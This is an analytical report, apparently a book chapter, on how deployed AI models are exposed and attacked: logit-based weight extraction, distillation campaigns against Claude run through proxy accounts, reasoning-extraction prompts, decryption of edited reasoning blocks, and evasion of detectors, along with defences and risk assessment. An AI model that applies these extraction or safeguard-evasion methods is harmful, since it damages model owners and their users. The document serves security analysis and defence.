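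In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues copied models from commercial services, but they had trained those models themselves. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues targeted models whose weights OpenAI and Google kept secret.

To choose its next token, a language model first condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers. It then multiplies that list by a matrix *W*, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

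scores = *W* · *g*(*x*)

Here *g*(*x*) is the condensed list for the prompt *x*, and *h* is the model's hidden dimension, a rough guide to its size. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the list of scores is much longer than *h*, but only *h* numbers determine it. If *h* were 2, the scores for any third prompt would be a weighted sum of the scores for the first two. An attacker who collects scores for enough prompts can therefore find *h* by counting how many of the lists are independent of each other. The same calculation gives *W*, apart from a change of coordinates that the attacker cannot determine from the scores.

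The interfaces returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, which should have made this impractical. But they also let customers raise the score of any token, and combining the two features was enough to work out the other tokens' probabilities.

The researchers recovered all of *W* for two of OpenAI's smaller models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, but did not publish it. They estimated that recovering that model's matrix would cost under $2,000. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), an independent study, estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension at about 4,096.

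The attack recovered only one layer, which is far from a working copy, and nobody has extended it to the rest of a production model. It does show that size alone doesn't protect a large commercial model from exact extraction. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. OpenAI stopped customers from combining adjusted scores with returned probabilities in the way the attack needed. This restriction was much narrower than hiding all scores and probably affected few customers. It doesn't rule out extraction, because the researchers also described a slower version that needs no probabilities.

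### Exposure that owners did not choose

OpenAI and Google at least knew that strangers were querying their models. Many owners are wrong about who can reach theirs.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, searched 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning models on the phone. In 41% of these, the developers had not protected the model, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy it. The researchers also tried to extract models from apps that used encryption or another protection, and succeeded with 66% of them by fairly simple means, since an app has to decrypt its model before using it. If that rate held for every protected app, about 80% of the 1,468 would have exposed their weights. Most of the extracted models were commercial products, for tasks such as recognising faces or reading bank cards.

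Criminals do take apart apps on this scale, though the ones on record were looking for passwords and access keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for credentials that developers had left inside. Keys matter for exposure because anyone who has one can use a service as if they were the customer. Members of the same criminal group stole a company's AI access keys from its software suppliers and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The AI provider had approved the customer but could not tell from that approval who was using the key.

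The other common leak is through servers left open to the internet. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. It normally accepts requests only from the same machine, but changing a setting can open it to the internet, and it doesn't require a password. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* (2025) reported more than 1,100 open Ollama servers, about a fifth of which had a model ready to answer requests. *Silent Brothers* (January 2026), by security researchers at SentinelLABS and Censys, counted 175,000 in 130 countries. Nearly half of those could also call tools, which let the model run code or contact other systems.

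These two counts don't show a 150-fold increase, because Cisco searched an existing index of internet devices, while the later count included every address that appeared at any time over 293 days. Home internet addresses change, so some machines were probably counted more than once. The later count still shows that open servers are common.

These servers mostly run models whose weights are already public, so extraction is hardly a concern. But a stranger can use the owner's computing power for free, ask a model without safeguards for harmful material, or reach files and systems through the model's tools. The owner may well have classified the model as internal and therefore given it the least protection.

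An organisation therefore needs an inventory before it can match protection to exposure. A list compiled from design documents would miss most of what these studies found, so the organisation has to scan its own addresses from outside, unpack its own apps, and check which keys are in use and from where. It should also list the models that outsiders can influence without querying them. These steps cost little compared with retraining a model, and closing an open port reduces exposure more than any defence in the laboratory comparisons.

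### How real attackers evade

Attackers in laboratory studies often use gradients or thousands of queries. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines how attacks differ in practice. One of its cases covers phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector, which compares a page's appearance with that of well-known brands. The attackers had used techniques such as blurring or cropping a logo, or changing the background. A person with ordinary image-editing software could do any of this without knowing that the detector used machine learning.

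MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its fraud cases are similarly low-tech. A man from New Jersey got past an automated identity check by pairing stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs. He filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefit in California and received at least $3.4 million. Two people in China used a phone with a tampered camera to feed a tax office's face recognition system video made from photographs, and collected about $77 million through false invoices.

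The more technical cases in ATLAS come mostly from researchers. In one case, researchers noticed that an email filter sold by Proofpoint wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed. They trained a surrogate model on those scores and used it to find wording that the real filter would let through. The filter nominally had only indirect exposure, but anyone who could read a delivered message could see its scores.

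These cases weaken the argument for adversarial training in many applications. The value of *g*, the accuracy a defence gains on attacked inputs, depends on which attacks people use. Training on tiny pixel changes does little to protect a face recogniser against a man in a wig. Suppose adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by 1.1 points, as it does for the leading model on CIFAR-10, but gains only 5 points against the attacks an operator faces. It is then worthwhile only if at least 18% of inputs are attacks, compared with 1.5% under laboratory conditions. The operator would do better to train on edited logos and check that a video comes from a real camera.

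However, simple attacks are common partly because they work. An attacker who can evade a detector by cropping a logo has no reason to learn gradient-based methods, but some attackers may switch to surrogate models once detectors handle cropped logos. Sophisticated evasions are also less likely to be recorded, because the victim may never notice them. Where one undetected evasion could kill someone, the record of simple attacks is a weak reason to skip robust training.

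### When one account hides many users

Attackers of language model services also tend to hide what they are doing from the operator's filters rather than defeat the filters with a clever prompt. Anthropic found a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps in which about three in four profiles were Claude playing a person. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude used more than 4,700 of these profiles to talk to at least 25,000 users, in about 2.36 million messages. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play product, and no single conversation showed that the user had been promised a human or was paying for each message.

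Filters have a similar problem with research that could be used for either medicine or weapons. Anthropic says that its biological classifier firmly blocked the subjects it was designed to block. But scientists at institutions linked to foreign states worked on toxins largely without interruption, because the classifier is designed to allow such research. The company concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

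Vetting requires knowing who the user is. One account in these biological cases belonged to a reseller that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A system that treats each account as one person would mistake these customers for a single, very active scientist with unusually varied interests.

### The distillation campaigns

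Resellers of this kind are also the main route for copying large language models, which companies now do on an industrial scale. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes authorised distillation from covertly collecting a model's outputs to replicate its abilities. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of such covert collection, attributing over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax.

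Together, the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges, or about 670 per account. Under the lender's limit of 100 queries a day, an account could send 670 within a week. The number per account also varied widely. Anthropic says that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it from proxy services, which open accounts under false names and resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of its other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it.

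Most of the prompts looked ordinary, such as a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. The campaigns were detectable only because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic traced the campaigns to particular companies through network addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other AI companies. In DeepSeek's case, accounts shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing.

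Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An operator therefore can't assume that a new model will be safe for a while after release, at least from a customer who is already collecting data.

The campaigns that Anthropic reported in September were much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
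|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The total is about 190 million, more than eleven times the February figure. Part of the increase may come from better detection. The numbers also don't measure how much training data each company obtained, because much of the traffic served other purposes. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to have Claude clean up data Zhipu had already collected. Other companies had Claude grade answers, write practice tasks or help develop their training software.

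Four of the operations have enough detail to calculate how hard each account worked.

| Operation | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning over ten days | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, passing on customers' requests over ten days | 5,380 | About 6 |

A limit of 100 requests a day would not have affected the average account in the last two operations. Alibaba could have kept up its peak traffic under that limit by using 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500. At the $50 per account assumed earlier for an identity check, those accounts would cost $1.5 million, which a company building a rival to Claude might be willing to pay. The same limit would have blocked an honest programmer by midday if their coding assistant sent several hundred requests a day.

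Moonshot's six exchanges a day came from its own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent some of their requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar with customers who used certain programming tools. Some of these customers had submitted passwords, company documents or police data, and probably did not know that an American company was receiving them.

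This kind of collection is very hard to recognise from the queries, and query-sequence detection would not flag them, because real people wrote them for real work. SenseTime went further and bought transcripts from vendors that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company, and Anthropic infers that it did this to collect such conversations.

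One company, which hid less well, sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Claude rejected the great majority, but the company then ran a larger campaign with the few techniques that had worked.

Anthropic also reports that every campaign targeted models that anyone could buy access to, and that it saw no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected customers. It says Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, but gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. Stronger protection on one model can therefore push an attacker to another, so an operator that protects only its newest model may achieve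 little.

### Other accusations, and the replies

OpenAI and Google have also reported attempts to copy their models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its reasoning. That campaign was much smaller than those against Claude, though nobody knows whether Google's models attracted less copying or Google chose to describe a smaller case.

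In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI formally accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said the companies spread requests over several providers so that no single one would see the whole campaign, switched routes automatically when a provider blocked them, and checked the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures. The agencies believe that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. This is a much stronger claim than that the campaigns happened, and a count of exchanges can't establish it. The agencies are also not an entirely independent source, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

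China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate but objects to the lack of permission and the false identities. Z.ai did not immediately reply to Reuters' questions about Anthropic's October announcement, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

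American law may not support the word "theft" either. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers a trade secret claim very unlikely to succeed, and points out that if every breach of a provider's terms counted as theft, the concept would have no limit. It takes the false identities and other ways around access controls more seriously, because they could fall under computer fraud law. This gives operators a practical reason to have access controls even when attackers can get past them, since a customer who lies to pass an identity check is easier to take to court.

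### The defences of October 2026

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic claimed in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that new measures had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. The measures focus on Claude's reasoning transcripts, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Distillers value these transcripts more than the answers because a student model can learn from them how to break a problem into steps.

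Anthropic already encrypted the transcripts. A customer's program receives each one as an encrypted block and sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue its reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers had found they could get Claude to decrypt a block and print its contents by editing the earlier part of the conversation. The service now checks that each block returns with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and reports an error if anything has changed. A developer who has a good reason to edit the conversation can have the blocks removed, and Claude then continues without them.

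On several recent models, only the account that created a block, or an account linked to it, can now use that block. Accounts in the same organisation are linked automatically. A distiller whose account Anthropic has banned can therefore no longer use its stored blocks from a new account. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that older models with weaker protection can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones, which blocks the switch Zhipu made from Fable to Opus 4.6, at least for reasoning that Fable has already produced.

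On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and some smaller models, the ban on editing covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees most distillation in new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the most capable models, it covers everyone. An attacker may respond by stealing or buying old accounts, and the proxy services already use stolen access keys.

As a second defence, Anthropic uses two classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning. According to KultureGeek, internal and external teams tried to get past them, and the company fixed the weaknesses those teams found.

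Anthropic also combines signals from different accounts, such as similar wording, shared payment methods and the timing of requests, so that it can trace a network to an organisation and act against the whole network. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them in less than two hours. At Alibaba's peak rate, two hours would have allowed about 250,000 exchanges, more than in the whole DeepSeek campaign reported in February.

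Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that it blocks. Before then, a failed attempt cost an attacker little beyond the account. If each blocked request costs one cent (an invented price), the company that tried 12,000 techniques would have paid about $120, which is unlikely to deter anyone. Charges add up in a campaign of millions of requests, but only if the distiller pays them. When a proxy service uses a stolen card or key, the victim pays until someone notices.

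### What the claimed reduction means

Anthropic measured the reasoning tokens extracted and says the amount is now 10 to 100 times lower. If a campaign as large as Alibaba's at its peak fell in the same proportion, it would still collect 30,000 to 300,000 exchanges a day. At the higher rate, it would match DeepSeek's February total in half a day, and at the lower rate, in five days. Anthropic's research found that distillation could substantially improve a model with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected, so even a 99% reduction may only delay a patient distiller.

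Anthropic puts the classifiers' false-positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, they could wrongly block up to 10,000 of every ten million legitimate requests. Anthropic would also charge some of the affected customers, because it bills for blocked requests where it considers the error rate this low.

The share of blocks that are mistakes depends on how much distillation remains. The next table assumes ten million legitimate requests, a false-positive rate of exactly 0.1%, and classifiers that catch an illustrative 90% of distillation.

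| Distillation requests | Caught | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 53% |

As more distillers give up, innocent customers make up a larger share of those blocked. A penalty that seems fair during a large campaign may therefore become hard to defend after it ends, even though the classifiers have not changed. An operator could respond by fining only accounts that are blocked repeatedly.

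The defences also forced some developers to rewrite their software, and removing reasoning blocks can make a task slower and more expensive. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic gave up what it called significant revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A smaller company that depends on each large customer might find that difficult.

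All of these figures come from Anthropic, and KultureGeek notes that no independent auditor has checked them. They cover only Anthropic's platform, so distillers who moved to another provider would look the same in the data as those who stopped.

### Attacks that nobody recorded

The reduction is also hard to verify because a company can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose distillers extract 100 units of data a month and the company detects 80. New defences then block most of the methods it knows about, and some distillers switch to methods it doesn't. If they now extract 50 units and the company detects 5, it will measure a fall of 94% when the real fall was 50%. Anthropic says it expects distillers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, and that it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences. There may have been one that it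 didn't detect, or the defences may be only weeks old and nobody has tried yet.

Companies also choose what to disclose. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and in the February report it argued that distillation strengthens the case for American controls on chip exports, a policy it had long supported. These interests don't make its account false, and details such as MiniMax's overnight switch to a new model would be odd to invent. But the public hears mostly about attacks that a company detected, attributed to someone it was willing to name, and had a reason to publicise. A bank that loses money to a crude trick against its fraud detector has good reason to keep quiet. The number of published attacks on each kind of system is therefore a poor estimate of how often attackers succeed.

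Providers could estimate part of what they miss by comparing lists of the proxy networks they have found. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If one provider finds 60 networks, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. Together the two providers have found 80, so about 20 remain undetected. The method assumes that each provider searches independently. Anthropic already passes technical clues to other AI companies, which helps them catch the same networks but would make the overlap too large and the estimate of undetected networks too low.

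## Surveys: what organisations expose and how they protect it

Companies that don't disclose attacks publicly may still describe their systems to researchers who promise anonymity. Surveys and interviews therefore cover models that rarely appear in incident reports, such as those that forecast sales or detect faults. Researchers can also use them to study how many operators let outsiders reach their models, and whether those operators protect the exposed models more. The main studies date from 2020 to 2023 and contain little about chatbots.

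For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one they spoke to the developer who led model building and to the person responsible for security. The paper's introduction gives the number that lacked the right tools to secure their models as 25 of 28, but its findings section gives 22 of 25, leaving out three government organisations that gave no satisfactory answer. Counting those three as lacking the tools would produce the higher figure, which Microsoft repeats in its later risk assessment. On either count, almost nine in ten lacked them. Most of the organisations worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and finance, and none was a start-up, so a broader sample might have done worse.

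Only five of the organisations had a working knowledge of these attacks, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Asked which attack would affect them most, ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, six chose theft of the model, and only two chose adversarial examples. The question measures severity, not exposure, since an organisation can fear an attack that no outsider could carry out. Siva Kumar and colleagues did not report who could query the models, so their figures can't show which of the unprepared organisations were in danger.

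### What outsiders can reach

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked about access directly in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between April and July 2023 they recruited 271 people who worked with machine learning, through personal contacts, social media, LinkedIn and online communities. They did not pay participants, and they excluded people who only used tools such as ChatGPT. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and anyone with several projects answered about one of them. About a quarter of participants skipped some questions, so the last column of the table shows the shares recalculated for those who answered.

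| Part of the system | Open to third parties | Closed | Open, among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% | 8% |
| Weights | 7.7% | 75.5% | 9% |
| Queries | 39.5% | 48.1% | 45% |
| Outputs | 49.1% | 37% | 57% |

The most common arrangement, at 32.8% of participants, was black-box access, in which outsiders could submit inputs and see the answers but could not reach the weights or the training data. Another 25.1% kept everything closed. In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but not see the answers, as with a spam filter. This indirect exposure is therefore fairly common, although few attack papers study it.

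The closed shares are probably too high. The questionnaire offered three answers: accessible to third parties, under access control, or not accessible at all. The published shares have no separate category for the middle answer, so Grosse and colleagues presumably counted it as closed. They also count clients, like employees, as people inside the company. A service that anyone can use after opening an account might therefore count as closed, although the companies that copied Claude used that kind of access.

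Participants also said how many queries a third party could make in total while the model was available. Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with the number of queries that published attacks need, using reviews of 11 papers on black-box evasion and 40 on copying models.

| Queries allowed in total | Participants | Evasion papers needing this many | Copying papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
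| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | About 16% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | About 16% | All 11 would fit | All 40 would fit |

The remaining 19% gave no answer. The questionnaire's lowest option was "fewer than 10", which the researchers appear to have treated as none. Operators mostly allowed either very few queries or any number, while most attack papers assumed a limit in between.

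### Which attacks the mismatch makes less urgent

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice. Their conclusion is most convincing for attacks that need the deployed model's weights. Only 4.1% of participants let outsiders both have the weights and submit inputs, as white-box evasion requires. Attribute inference, which uses the weights to work out general properties of the training data, is a similarly rare threat in practice. Most operators in the sample could reasonably deal with other attacks first.

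White-box methods still matter when an attacker can apply them to a surrogate. Almost half the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned somebody else's model. If the original is public, an attacker can use it as the surrogate, so these operators should test against transfer attacks even if their own versions are private.

Only 6.6% of participants had training data that third parties could access, but outsiders can also poison a model by planting material on public websites and waiting for an operator to collect it. Among participants whose own training data were closed, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, while about 42% said that at least 1% of their data came from public sources. Poisoning remains possible for the second group, and an attack that needs only a small share of the data would be the most realistic. However, 13 of the 16 poisoning papers in the comparison assumed that an attacker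 could alter 10% to 30% of the data.

The number of queries an attack needs makes a large difference to how many systems it could work against. An attack that takes more than 100,000 queries could work against only about 16% of the systems in the sample, while one that takes fewer than 100 could work against between 29% and 44%, depending on the exact number. Attacks that need many queries are therefore less urgent for an operator with a strict query limit, but no less urgent for operators with no limit, who make up about a third of those whose models outsiders can query. Grosse and colleagues point out that adding a limit is straightforward, but an operator could remove one just as easily.

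A strict limit can also give false comfort, because many of the models in the survey were small. Just over half of participants had inputs with 10 to 1,000 features, far fewer than a typical photograph has. Researchers have mostly studied larger, more complex models. Apruzzese counted 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and 78 of them considered only deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

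A competitor could copy the lender's 20-feature model from exact scores within a lifetime limit of 99 queries, but would need at least five accounts if it saw only labels. Grosse and colleagues planned to ask whether operators withheld confidence scores, but dropped the question after trial runs because it was too specific for such a varied sample. The survey therefore doesn't show how many of the services with query limits were still easy to copy.

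The researchers also found no significant correlation between the number of features and the number of queries allowed. If operators had based their limits on how hard their models were to copy, they would probably have allowed fewer queries for smaller models.

### Whether protection follows exposure

Practitioners use exposure to decide which attacks to worry about. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people, recruited mainly through direct messages in online machine learning communities. The researchers described each attack in two sentences, without naming it, and asked why it was or wasn't relevant. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders could not reach the data (14 mentions). Lack of access was also the most common reason for dismissing evasion (11 mentions). Seven participants dismissed model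 theft because outsiders could not query their models, and others did so because they replaced their models too often for a copy to keep its value.

This is proportionate, but it depends on people judging their exposure correctly. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) describes two participants who misjudged theirs. One worked for a contractor that offered models through a public interface and thought that evasion required breaking into the company's internal systems, when the public interface was enough. The other worked at a bank whose clients could query models trained on sensitive financial data. This participant relied on the security team to stop an attack before it reached the models, but ordinary network security does not stop an authorised client from querying the models and studying the answers.

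Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people about why companies neglect attacks on machine learning models. They recruited them on the freelancing website Upwork, paid $89 for a 90-minute interview and did not mention security in the advertisement, to avoid over-recruiting people interested in it. Nearly half had never heard of such attacks. Only one had a defence in place, only one had tested a model against attacks before release, and none monitored for attacks afterwards.

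Some of this neglect may be sensible. Many of the 21 worked on tasks such as sales or financial forecasting, and a company loses little by leaving a forecasting model undefended if only its own staff can use it. Mink and colleagues did not sort the participants by exposure, so their finding that all but one had no defence does not show how many were underprotected. The lack of testing and monitoring is harder to justify, because a team that never looks for attacks cannot tell whether it has judged its exposure correctly.

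Participants gave several reasons for the lack of defences:

- Nobody was responsible for the security of the models, and several people assumed that it was another team's job.
- Projects were too short to leave time for learning about defences.
- Customers might not accept lower accuracy, especially a bank that would lose money from it.
- Research papers were hard to turn into working software, and nobody knew of a ready-made tool.

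The only participant who recalled a project that required protection against these attacks worked in defence, and said that attacks were common there. Similarly, in the 2022 survey, participants who had experienced attacks, expected to become a target or had used machine learning for longer reported more security measures, such as incident response plans. Organisation size made no significant difference. Grosse and colleagues did not ask how far outsiders could reach each model, so they could not test whether exposure itself leads to more protection. But if operators mostly respond to attacks they have noticed, newly exposed models will tend to be underprotected.

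Security staff don't seem to decide how much access outsiders get either. In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues tested seven possible influences on access, including security knowledge and company size, and found no significant relationship with any of them. They suggest that the business model, application or industry may matter more. Because they ran 56 tests, they used a very strict threshold for significance and may have missed weaker relationships. Still, an operator that chooses access for commercial reasons needs a separate step to match protection to that access.

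Matching protection to exposure also requires looking beyond the model. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 practitioners at small European companies and asked them to draw their systems. The participants often drew whole workflows with several components, whereas researchers usually study a single model. The drawings are a better guide to exposure than the model alone, since an email filter, for example, can reveal its scores through a message header outside the model. But participants also confused different kinds of attack, and might start by discussing evasion and end with cryptographic keys. Only six of the 14 who completed a questionnaire said that security was on their company's machine learning checklist, compared with 13 for performance.

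Newer studies ask related questions, whose answers would not update the 2023 figures on access. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) asked 62 people how safe they felt loading model files shared by others, which matters because many operators build on such files. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) aimed to test whether a background in security, privacy or machine learning affects how worried professionals are.

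### Who answered, and what they could know

Grosse and colleagues report a margin of error of about 6%, which would be right for a random sample of 271. Their participants were volunteers, mostly from companies based in Europe or North America, so the true uncertainty is larger. Participants with several projects could choose which to describe, and the questionnaire suggested picking a favourite. They may not have chosen their most exposed or least protected project.

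Respondents can also report only the attacks and access they know about. In the 2022 survey, 24 of the 139 said that someone had got around one of their systems, but only five described something that Grosse and colleagues could identify as an attack on machine learning. Two of those five were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the participants doubted were deliberate. In 2023 the researchers asked people to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers clustered around 50 and were too uninformative to use. A low number of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare. The figures for closed weights can also miss access that respondents don't know about, since the researchers who unpacked Android apps found many models that anyone could extract.

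The most exposed operators may be missing from the surveys. Bieringer and colleagues approached two large multinational companies, and both refused after internal risk assessments. About a third of the participants in the 2023 survey worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and each answer counted equally, regardless of how many people used the system.

Suppose 99 companies each run an internal model with 100 users, and one company runs a public model with 10 million. In a survey of all 100 companies, 1% of models would be public, although that model has 99.9% of the users. Readers could correctly infer that most operators need little protection against outsiders, but they would learn almost nothing about the model that outsiders are most likely to attack.

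## Risk assessments and official guidance that turn exposure into requirements

A risk assessment can be a separate step that matches a model's protection to its exposure. An assessor lists the attacks a model might face, judges how likely and how harmful each would be, chooses measures, and records the risk that remains. Most of the inputs are expert opinions rather than measurements, but the assessment puts them in a form that other people can check.

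Suppose a bank has a classifier for detecting fake passports and driving licences from photographs. Branch staff could use it on documents at the counter, partners such as forty car-hire firms could submit photographs through an interface, or new customers could photograph their own documents in a public app. In every case, the model stays on the bank's servers.

### Output by role, and the price of transparency

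NCSC's principles are the least formal of the main methods. They contain no scores, and their introduction says they are not a checklist or a way to grade a system. On exposure, they advise that an open, web-hosted system may need more defence than a closed one. The bank's app therefore needs more protection than its branch tool, but the principles don't specify how much more.

NCSC advises the designer to work out what would happen if the error rate suddenly rose and how anybody would notice, because an operator can't rely on the model to detect its own mistakes. It also suggests fixed rules outside the model. For example, the bank could compare each document number with a register of stolen passports, which works however cleverly a forger has altered the photograph.

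The advice on output is to match the level of detail to the user. An ordinary user, an engineer servicing the system and an administrator diagnosing errors each need a different amount. Less trusted users can be given a summary or a chart instead of raw values, or less precise values at a slower rate. The default setting should be safe.

| User | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Customer in the app | "Accepted" or "please visit a branch" |
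| Partner | "Accepted" or "referred to the bank" |
| Branch clerk | The decision, and which part of the document to examine |
| Engineer | Exact scores, with every query logged |

Restricting output can also hurt honest users, because they often want the same information as attackers. If the app explains that the hologram looks wrong, an honest customer can tilt the phone and try again, but a forger learns which part of the forgery to improve. The bank can reduce this conflict by separating feedback about the photograph from feedback about the document. The message "The picture is too dark" helps nearly all honest customers and gives a forger very little information. Customers the model wrongly rejects still deserve a reason, which a clerk can give in person.

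Publishing information about the model raises the same problem on a larger scale. NCSC accepts that openness benefits the field, and that responsible disclosure after an attack improves security elsewhere. But attackers often begin with reconnaissance, so NCSC recommends that people from several backgrounds review marketing material, privacy policies and research papers before release. For example, the bank could publish its overall error rate without much risk, but forgers could use error rates for each type of document to choose which type to forge. The reviewers should also consider where the model may be used later, because details that are harmless while only clerks use the classifier will still be public if the bank moves it to the app.

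By Kerckhoffs's principle, the bank's other measures should still be good enough once an attacker knows all of this.

### Rating the threats

Microsoft's risk assessment adds ratings, including one for likelihood, which depends mainly on the availability of the model and of attack techniques. Exposure determines the model's availability, which an operator can reduce by restricting access to the interface, dividing up the network or limiting the query rate. The availability of attack techniques depends mostly on what researchers and criminals have published, so it is about the same for all three of the bank's deployments.

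Microsoft suggests rating severity by how a model is used. A model is critical if it handles sensitive personal data, supports critical infrastructure, or could contribute to injury or death, while models outside production can rank as low or informational. Sensitive personal data appears under both "critical" and "high", so a classifier that handles passports belongs in one of those two levels wherever the bank deploys it.

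The assessment includes starting ratings for five attacks, listed here from highest to lowest impact. Membership inference is one kind of inference attack, and inversion means reconstructing the training data.

| Impact | Attack | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| High | Inversion | Medium |
| High | Poisoning | Low |
| Medium | Evasion | High |
| Medium | Inference | Medium |
| Low | Extraction | High |

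A third rating, exploitability, matches likelihood for every attack, so it adds no information. More importantly, the table gives each attack only one likelihood. A bank that copied it would give the branch tool and the public app the same ratings, although far more people can reach the model through the app. Microsoft intends the table only as a starting point and recommends that security architects, machine learning engineers and red-teamers fill in their own.

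The bank's version might look like this.

| Threat | Branch | Partners | Public app | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: a forged document passes | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Extraction: somebody copies the classifier | Low | Medium | High | Medium |
| Inference: somebody learns whose documents trained it | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Inversion: somebody reconstructs a document | Low | Low | Medium | High |
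| Poisoning: forgeries enter the training data | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

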